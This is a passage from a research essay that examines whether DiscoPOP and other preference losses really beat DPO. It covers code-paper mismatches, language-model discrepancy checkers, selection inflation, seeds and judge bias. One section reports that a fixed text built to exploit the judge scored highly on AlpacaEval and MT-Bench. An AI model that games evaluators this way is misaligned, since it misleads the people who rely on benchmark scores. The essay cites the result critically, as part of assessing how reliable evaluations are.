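None of the four tests checks whether a pair's loss depends on the other pairs in its batch, as it does in DBAQL, AQL and AQFL. Under DBAQL at β = 0.05, the sky question has a loss of 0.744 if the other pair on the GPU also has a margin of 3, and 0.613 if the other pair has a margin of −7. With such losses, changing the number of pairs per GPU also changes the objective. A fifth test could compute the same pair's loss in batches with different other pairs. It should include a batch of one, for which DBAQL and AQFL return an undefined value because PyTorch's default variance needs at least two numbers.

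Tests on the loss function also miss errors elsewhere in the training code, such as averaging the log-probabilities over tokens before passing them to the loss. They do not show which version of the code or which β produced a given score, so the search has to save both with every result.

### Language models as checkers

Reviewers rarely open the code repository while reading a paper, according to *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing drafts. The system compares each claim about the method with the source files. It reports an error if a described component is missing from the code. If the paper and the configuration file name different optimisers, it only gives a warning, because the file may be out of date.

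Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured how well language models find such discrepancies. Their dataset, SciCoQA, contains 92 real cases and 543 synthetic ones, which they created mostly by having GPT-5 make small changes to real repositories in computer science, physics and other fields. They gave each of 22 models a paper and its code, asked it to list the discrepancies, and used another model to judge whether the list included the known one.

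The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 41.3% of the real discrepancies and 70.0% of the synthetic ones, although it had an advantage on the synthetic ones because it had created them. Models did worst when the code contained something that the paper left out, because the paper then has no statement to check the code against. They also did worse with long inputs. GPT-5 found 77.5% of the discrepancies when the relevant file was within about the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when it came after about 131,000.

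Most of the models' reports were correct. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' reports on 20 papers by hand and combined the confirmed discrepancies with those already in the dataset, for a total of 129, or more than six per paper. The table shows precision (the share of a model's reports that were correct) and recall (the share of the 129 discrepancies that it found).

| Model | Precision | Recall |
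|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are inflated because the three models' own findings make up much of the list. An automatic comparison with the same list gave a precision of 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.7% for GPT-5 Mini. These precision figures are probably too low, because any valid discrepancy missing from the list counted as an error.

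When a model reports a mismatch in a loss function, a numerical test can follow up on the report. In one real case in SciCoQA, a paper penalises negative values of a quantity ξ with min(ξ, 0)², but the code computes max(ξ, 0)². For ξ = −2, the paper's penalty is 4 and the code's is 0, and for ξ = 2 the values are swapped. Comparing the code with the formula on random inputs would reveal the mismatch on the first draw.

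Newer models and a better division of labour have raised recall considerably. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between several agents, each a language model with its own task. One agent extracts claims from the paper and another looks for them in the code. The system then picks out important choices in the code and looks for them in the paper, which helps find choices the paper omits. Searching both ways produces many false alarms, so two further agents clarify what the paper claims, and a filter removes trivial details.

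They tested the system on SciCoQA's 92 real discrepancies. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages and exclude valid discrepancies that are not in the dataset.

| Model | Method | Found, out of 92 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Single model | 54 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Several agents, no clarifying or filtering | 69 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Dude | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single model | 59 | 4 |
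| GPT-5.5 | Several agents, no clarifying or filtering | 68 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Dude | 76 | 3 |

Dude's recall with GPT-5.5 was 82.6%, compared with 64.1% for GPT-5.5 alone. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because Liu and colleagues used a different judge. GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model, so recall may be higher now. But people had already noticed every discrepancy in this test, and unreported ones may be harder to find. On 20 recent conference papers, Dude with GPT-5.4 reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones.

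In one discrepancy that Dude missed, the code used a sigmoid to confine a module's outputs to between 0 and 1, while the paper described unbounded outputs. The wording doesn't conflict, so finding the problem requires working out what range of numbers the code can produce. The mismatch in DiscoPOP's gate is similarly hard to spot, because the code and the formula both have a sigmoid in the same place and differ only in its input. A numerical test at two values of β reveals that difference immediately.

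The Dude paper gives two different F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for GPT-5.4. One table lists 0.9367, but the main results list 86.55% and give 93.67% as the precision. The first table apparently mislabels precision as F1.

Telling sound projects from unsound ones is harder than finding individual discrepancies. Shen and colleagues checked 96 projects by hand and found conflicts between report and code in 28. Their system, ReAgent, which also used GPT-5.4, caught 23 of the 28 by reading the code, but the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 16 other projects. An earlier auditing method that they adapted for comparison caught all 28 but flagged 94 of the 96 projects. ReAgent's code reading caught seven of the eight projects whose results had been reproduced despite a conflict. The sample excludes another 92 projects that they could not check, mostly because datasets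 or trained models were unavailable.

Authors can also check a paper as they write it. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a project in which an agent matched each algorithm in the manuscript to the function that implements it. A script then recalculated the manuscript's 77 quantitative claims from the saved results, and all of them matched. Such a script would catch a mistyped result, but it would have missed the error in DiscoPOP's local minimum, where the correct number has the wrong label.

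## What mismatches do to reported gains

A higher score can support three claims. The weakest is that one trained model beat another on a particular test. A stronger claim is that the loss is better, so anyone who trains with it should expect higher scores. The strongest adds a reason the loss works, for example that it stops a model from fitting doubtful labels.

A mismatch usually leaves the score alone and weakens what people conclude from it.

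| Mismatch | "This run scored higher" | "This loss is better" | "It is better for the stated reason" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric differs from what people want | Still true | True only in the metric's sense of "better" | The reason may explain only how to please the judge |
| The evaluated loss differs from the searched loss | Still true | True at most of the evaluated loss | The reason has to fit the evaluated loss |
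| The formula differs from the code | Still true | True at most of the code | The reason may describe a calculation that nobody ran |

When the training loss and the evaluation metric are mismatched, a lower loss can accompany worse answers, so the loss cannot replace an evaluation score. Chance and uneven tuning could also make the two bolder claims wrong, even when the code matches every formula.

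### DiscoPOP's scores

The table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and DBAQL, the loss with the highest search score. It also includes an earlier DPO model from Hugging Face, whose training recipe Lu and colleagues say they reproduced. The last column shows DiscoPOP's lead over their own DPO model divided by the standard error of the difference, which is calculated from the reported errors and assumes the two scores are independent.

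| Test | DPO | Released DPO model | DiscoPOP | DBAQL | DiscoPOP's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.888 | 7.810 | 7.916 | 7.978 | +0.028 | None printed |
| AlpacaEval against GPT-4 | 11.23 | 11.99 | 13.21 | 10.68 | +1.98 | 1.4 |
| The same, length-controlled | 12.81 | 14.73 | 14.78 | 11.41 | +1.97 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval against the starting model | 78.72 | 75.75 | 79.27 | 72.06 | +0.55 | 0.3 |
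| The same, length-controlled | 63.34 | 59.88 | 65.18 | 54.40 | +1.84 | 4.2 |
| Summaries against human-preferred ones | 88.27 | – | 87.63 | 84.71 | −0.64 | −0.4 |
| The same, length-controlled | 82.82 | – | 81.88 | 78.68 | −0.94 | Error printed as 0.00 |
| Summaries against the starting model | 54.38 | – | 53.46 | 52.55 | −0.92 | −0.4 |
| The same, length-controlled | 54.64 | – | 55.10 | 55.14 | +0.46 | Error printed as 0.00 |

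Every lead in the table holds for the two trained models compared. DiscoPOP is ahead of DPO on all the dialogue tests, and DPO is slightly ahead on three of the four summary measures. The lead on MT-Bench totals four or five rating points across 160 ratings.

The search score was a poor guide to the later tests. DBAQL led on MT-Bench but came last of the seven discovered losses in length-controlled win rate against the starting model, almost 9 points below DPO. Across the seven losses, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.25, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With GPT-4 as the opponent, the correlation is +0.14. Seven losses are too few to generalise from, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant. All seven had also beaten DPO in the search, so their scores fall in a narrow band where chance strongly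 affects the ranking.

### Two models, one loss

Comparing the released DPO model with the other DPO model gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the loss stays the same. They differ by 0.078 on MT-Bench, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead, and by 3.46 points in length-controlled win rate against the starting model, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead. The released model has the lower win rate against the starting model but the higher one against GPT-4, where it is level with DiscoPOP.

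Some unreported difference in training could have contributed to these gaps, so they may not be due to chance alone. But they are a reason for caution about the printed standard errors, which come from the AlpacaEval software and reflect variation between prompts. These errors estimate how much one trained model's score might change with a different set of questions, but they leave out the variation from retraining the model with the data in another order.

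The length-controlled errors are probably too small even for the variation they are meant to cover. For DPO against the starting model, length control reduces the error from 1.26 to 0.30. An adjustment can make an estimate more precise, but on the summaries the error falls below 0.001, which is too precise for 694 comparisons. The software fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, and for the summaries Lu and colleagues left prompt difficulty out of that model. Every prompt therefore has the same fitted win rate once length is held equal. The error would be close to zero if the software measured how much that rate varies between prompts rather than how uncertain the fit is.

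If so, the table's figure of 4.2 standard errors is much too high. With the errors printed for the ordinary win rates, a lead of 1.84 points would be about one standard error. A calculation from the judge's individual verdicts could settle this. It should compare the two models prompt by prompt because both answered the same questions, so their errors are not independent.

### The best of a hundred

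Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score. Suppose that 100 losses are all exactly as good as DPO and that each measured score has a normally distributed error. A few lines of Python simulate the lead of the best one:

```
import numpy as np
scores = np.random.normal(7.888, 0.09, size=(10_000, 100))
print(scores.max(axis=1).mean() - 7.888)    # about 0.23
```

The standard deviation of 0.09 comes from three MT-Bench scores for practically the same loss. The two DPO models scored 7.888 and 7.810, and the candidate that only subtracted 0.1 from the margin scored 7.709. In the simulation, the best of 100 equal losses leads by 0.23 on average, whereas the actual winner, DBAQL, led by 0.09.

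Three scores give only a weak estimate of the noise, and many of the 100 candidates had little chance of winning because they were clearly worse than DPO. The next table therefore gives the expected lead for fewer contenders and for less noise.

| Losses as good as DPO | Expected lead, noise 0.05 | Expected lead, noise 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

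Chance alone could have produced DBAQL's lead in nearly all of these cases. Some of the losses may still have been better than DPO, but the search scores are no evidence of it. Testing the winner again removes the inflation, because its luck in the first test does not carry over. Selection would explain why DBAQL had no lead on AlpacaEval, but not why it fell so far behind.

That drop is puzzling because DBAQL is practically the same as DPO once training is under way. Either the first few updates matter more than the rest, or results vary widely between runs.

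Lu and colleagues also tested all seven losses on AlpacaEval and the other tasks, then chose one to name DiscoPOP because of its results there and its unusual shape. AlpacaEval was therefore a held-out test for the search, but not for this choice. If repeat runs vary as much as the two DPO models did, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the best of seven equally good losses would lead by 3.3 points on average. Even if only the three losses that did well count as contenders, the average lead would be 2.1 points, which is more than DiscoPOP's 1.84-point lead over DPO.

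### What can be said for DiscoPOP

A defender of DiscoPOP could reply that the case for it rests on more than a single result that might be due to chance. DiscoPOP beat DPO on all four AlpacaEval measures, and so did two other discovered losses. On one measure, DiscoPOP's lead is well outside its reported error. The training settings came from a DPO recipe, which if anything favoured DPO. The later rewriting does not affect these results, because they all used β = 0.05.

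The point about the rewriting is correct, but the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks. All four measures use the same trained models, two of them are the other two adjusted for length, and the three winning losses were compared with a single DPO model. If that model was poor, all three losses would have looked good. Against GPT-4 with length control, they lead the released DPO model by 0.05 to 0.82 points instead of 2 to 3.

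The recipe may have favoured DPO, but the search had the advantage of more attempts. It tried about 100 losses at fixed settings, while DPO had one set of settings. If someone had tried 100 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, its best score would have risen too, partly through better settings and partly through luck.

These results don't establish whether DiscoPOP has a small real advantage in dialogue or none. They do make it unlikely that DiscoPOP is much worse than DPO at β = 0.05, which is respectable for a loss that GPT-4 wrote.

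The explanations for DiscoPOP's success have less support. Lu and colleagues suggest that a good loss may need to blend the logistic and exponential losses and perhaps be non-convex. But blending them is not enough, since an equal mix had a length-controlled win rate of only 57.48% against the starting model, about 6 points below DPO. DiscoPOP did 7.7 points better than the equal mix, so its gate might make the blend work. This is the best evidence for the gate, but it comes from one run of each loss. The two other losses that beat DPO, AQFL and the one that halves the weight of pairs with negative margins, have no exponential part.

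### When every loss gets the same treatment

DiscoPOP was one of many losses that appeared in 2023 and 2024 with reported gains over DPO. When several groups later compared such losses under the same conditions, most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. Each started from the same fine-tuned model and was tried with at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. With 500 test items, each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these seven are indistinguishable.

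Tuning changed some methods' results much more than switching between tuned losses did. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) originally trains on an imitation term and a preference term at once and has no β. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this version had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 14.8%. Moving the imitation into a separate earlier stage and training on the preference term alone raised that to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. In a further experiment, adding and tuning a β raised ORPO's score by 3.46 points and that of a related method, ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), by 8.27. On the summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, so a paper that compared a new loss with untuned ASFT could have reported an enormous gain.

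The improved ORPO, however, adds a parameter to the published loss and drops a term, so its results are evidence about a modified loss. The same is true of DiscoPOP's film-review results. Gorbatovski and colleagues state these changes openly and don't present them as a new method, but a reader who uses ORPO as originally published should not expect 24.1%.

They report that after tuning, the methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". That slightly understates the differences, since ORPO did best overall in their main experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, though the confidence intervals overlap. They also found that it seemed to matter whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, while pointwise losses, such as ASFT, push one score up and the other down separately. With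 the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods did better as a group than the four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two labelled groups of four, and the real split was the most extreme, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

That p-value would mean little if the researchers had tried many ways of grouping the methods, but the same separation appeared with a second model family, Mistral, which makes it more convincing. Results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. DPO and DiscoPOP are both pairwise, so this finding gives no reason to expect a large difference between them.

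### Twenty variants and five seeds

Gorbatovski and colleagues focused on tuning, while Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, focused more on repetition. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, running each method five times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Li tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers, so no judge was involved.

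DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average and ORPO, the best alternative, solved 53.9%. Taken alone, that difference has a p-value of 0.013. But with 19 comparisons, about one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all the losses were equally good. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0026. At that threshold, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

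Li's conclusion that work on new losses is largely wasted effort goes further than the evidence. The study reportedly had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, yet ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant. Because DPO's scores varied by 2.3 points between runs, five runs per loss could reliably detect only differences of roughly 7 points or more. The experiment rules out a very large advantage for any loss at these settings, but it would have missed a gain the size of DiscoPOP's.

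The settings were also the methods' untuned defaults. This may have hurt SimPO, which averages log-probabilities per token and so needs a larger β than DPO. With the values used, β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, the weight on a pair only falls from 0.62 to 0.60 when the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities grows from 0 to 1. Training therefore keeps pushing almost as hard on pairs that the model has already learned.

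The same study shows how a bug can undermine an error bar. In the first runs, the training code did not pass the user's chosen seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so that component always used seed 0. Three DPO runs with supposedly different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. After fixing the code, Li obtained an average of 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61. The original runs would have looked like very strong evidence if a table had listed them as three seeds with no variation.

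The correction may not have been applied to every experiment. In the comparison of 20 losses, all five seeds ended training with the same loss value for 12 of the losses, but the results table lists some variation in accuracy for all 20. Identical training should give identical answers here, because the model always picked the most probable next token. The paper does not explain the variation, so its p-values need caution as well.

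Rankings also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% compared with 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of that gap comes from the strict rule used to extract final answers, which requires a particular format. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO drops 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and supervised fine-tuning gains 3.9 points to reach about 80.3%. Even on an exact-answer test, scores can therefore depend on formatting as well as the skill being tested.

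*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger comparison, covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. According to Li, however, it used a single model size and so could not have detected such reversals.

### Data, and a pattern in new papers

The choice of preference pairs can matter more than the choice among well-tuned losses. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and all training settings fixed and changed only the dataset. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an average benchmark score of 50.09, they obtained 53.96 with the best of five public datasets and 50.16 with the worst. The worst dataset consists only of programming tasks and raised one programming score from 57.9 to 70.7 while lowering several others. Two papers that report gains for different losses on different data are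 therefore hard to compare.

New papers still often report that earlier alternatives to DPO do not beat it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), for example, finds this for CPO and KTO, while its own method beats all the others by about 6 points in one setting. That improvement may well be real. But people naturally spend more time tuning their own method, and uneven tuning is a likely cause if every new method does best in the paper that introduces it and then loses in the next one.

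*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no consistent gain over DPO from IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO when generating product reviews. For CPO, it cites a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials instead of the preference loss, so readers may not be able to tell which code ran even from a baseline's name.

A weak baseline need not mislead readers if researchers say how they tuned it. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tuned only the learning rate for two rival methods, both of which performed worse than the untrained starting point. They reported this and drew no conclusions about those methods.

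### What the judge prefers

Repeated runs and tuned baselines do not help if the judge rewards the wrong thing. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a fixed text unrelated to the question won 86.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, higher than any genuine model at the time.

The text was designed to exploit the judge, and there is no evidence that ordinary preference training produces similar text. The result shows that a high score does not guarantee a useful answer, which matters most when a search optimises the judge's score directly. The DiscoPOP search could change only the loss, not the answers themselves, so such an exploit was much less likely.

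Subtler biases are a more realistic problem. Tsai and colleagues studied a method in which, each round, a model writes several answers, GPT-4o rates them alongside its own answer, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was also the judge for this evaluation. When a larger Llama model did the rating and supplied the example answers, the gain was 62% as large. GPT-4o may be a better teacher, or it may favour answers from models it helped train.

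Tsai and colleagues cite later research that supports the second possibility, finding that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average bias was about 24% when the judge and the data source were the same model and 3–9% when they only belonged to the same family. They also point out that training with SimPO had already lifted an 8-billion-parameter model above the 70-billion-parameter version on AlpacaEval, so beating a much larger model there is not evidence alone of a better algorithm.

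Some of this applies to DiscoPOP. Part of its training data comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. GPT-4 models also judged both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so AlpacaEval tested the search's results on new questions but without an independent judge. All the losses used the same data, so a general bias towards GPT-4's preferences would raise every score. The comparison between losses would also be biased if one loss fitted those preferences more closely than another.

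Since 2024, researchers have more often added problems with exact answers to their evaluations, as Gorbatovski and colleagues and Li did, and some have used newer judges. But research on preference losses still uses the old benchmarks. In October 2026, *LSC-DPO* compared its method, which adjusts the strength of the training signal as a model learns, with ten others on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

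### The evidence a claim needs

Researchers need only the score, the model and the test to claim that a run scored higher. To claim that a loss is better, they also have to specify exactly which loss they tested, by freezing the code before the final test and saving it with β, the other settings and every score. If they later have to change the code, as Lu and colleagues did for the film reviews, they need to give the changed version its own name and report its results separately.

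The baseline should be tuned as much as the new method. In the DiscoPOP setting, one training run takes about four GPU-hours, so trying DPO with six values of β and four learning rates would take about 96 GPU-hours, a quarter of what DiscoPOP's search used. Researchers should choose the best settings on one set of questions and report results on another, because picking the best of 24 noisy scores also inflates the result.

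The number of seeds needed depends on how much runs vary. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.84 points would require about 30 runs of each loss if the standard deviation between runs is 2.4 points, but only about six if it is 1 point. Even the larger number would take around 240 GPU-hours. Confirming the 0.028 lead on MT-Bench would take about 160 runs of each loss, which is hardly worthwhile for so small a gain. It is also worth checking that runs with different seeds end with different weights.

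The final test must be one that was not used to choose the loss. AlpacaEval can no longer be that test for DiscoPOP. A new set of questions with human raters, or with a judge from another company, would test whether the gain is more than a fit to GPT-4's preferences. Researchers should name the one loss they are testing before they see any results.

Claims about a range of β need a sweep using the loss that the search found. For DiscoPOP, that means training with the discovered code, the published formula and DPO at the same values of β, and also comparing the three with each at its best β. The code and the formula should agree at β = 0.05, apart from rounding, which provides a check on the implementation. Any difference between them at other values would show how much rewriting the code as the formula matters in practice.

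Testing the explanation for a gain requires an experiment that removes the supposed cause and changes as little else as possible. For DiscoPOP's dip, this is easy to do by changing the constant τ. With β fixed at 0.05, raising τ from 0.05 to 0.12 removes the dip but keeps a gate that depends on the margin. Raising τ much further holds the gate near 0.5 and turns DiscoPOP into the equal mix. If the models trained at 0.05 and 0.12 do equally well and only the equal mix does worse, the gain comes from the gate rather than the dip.
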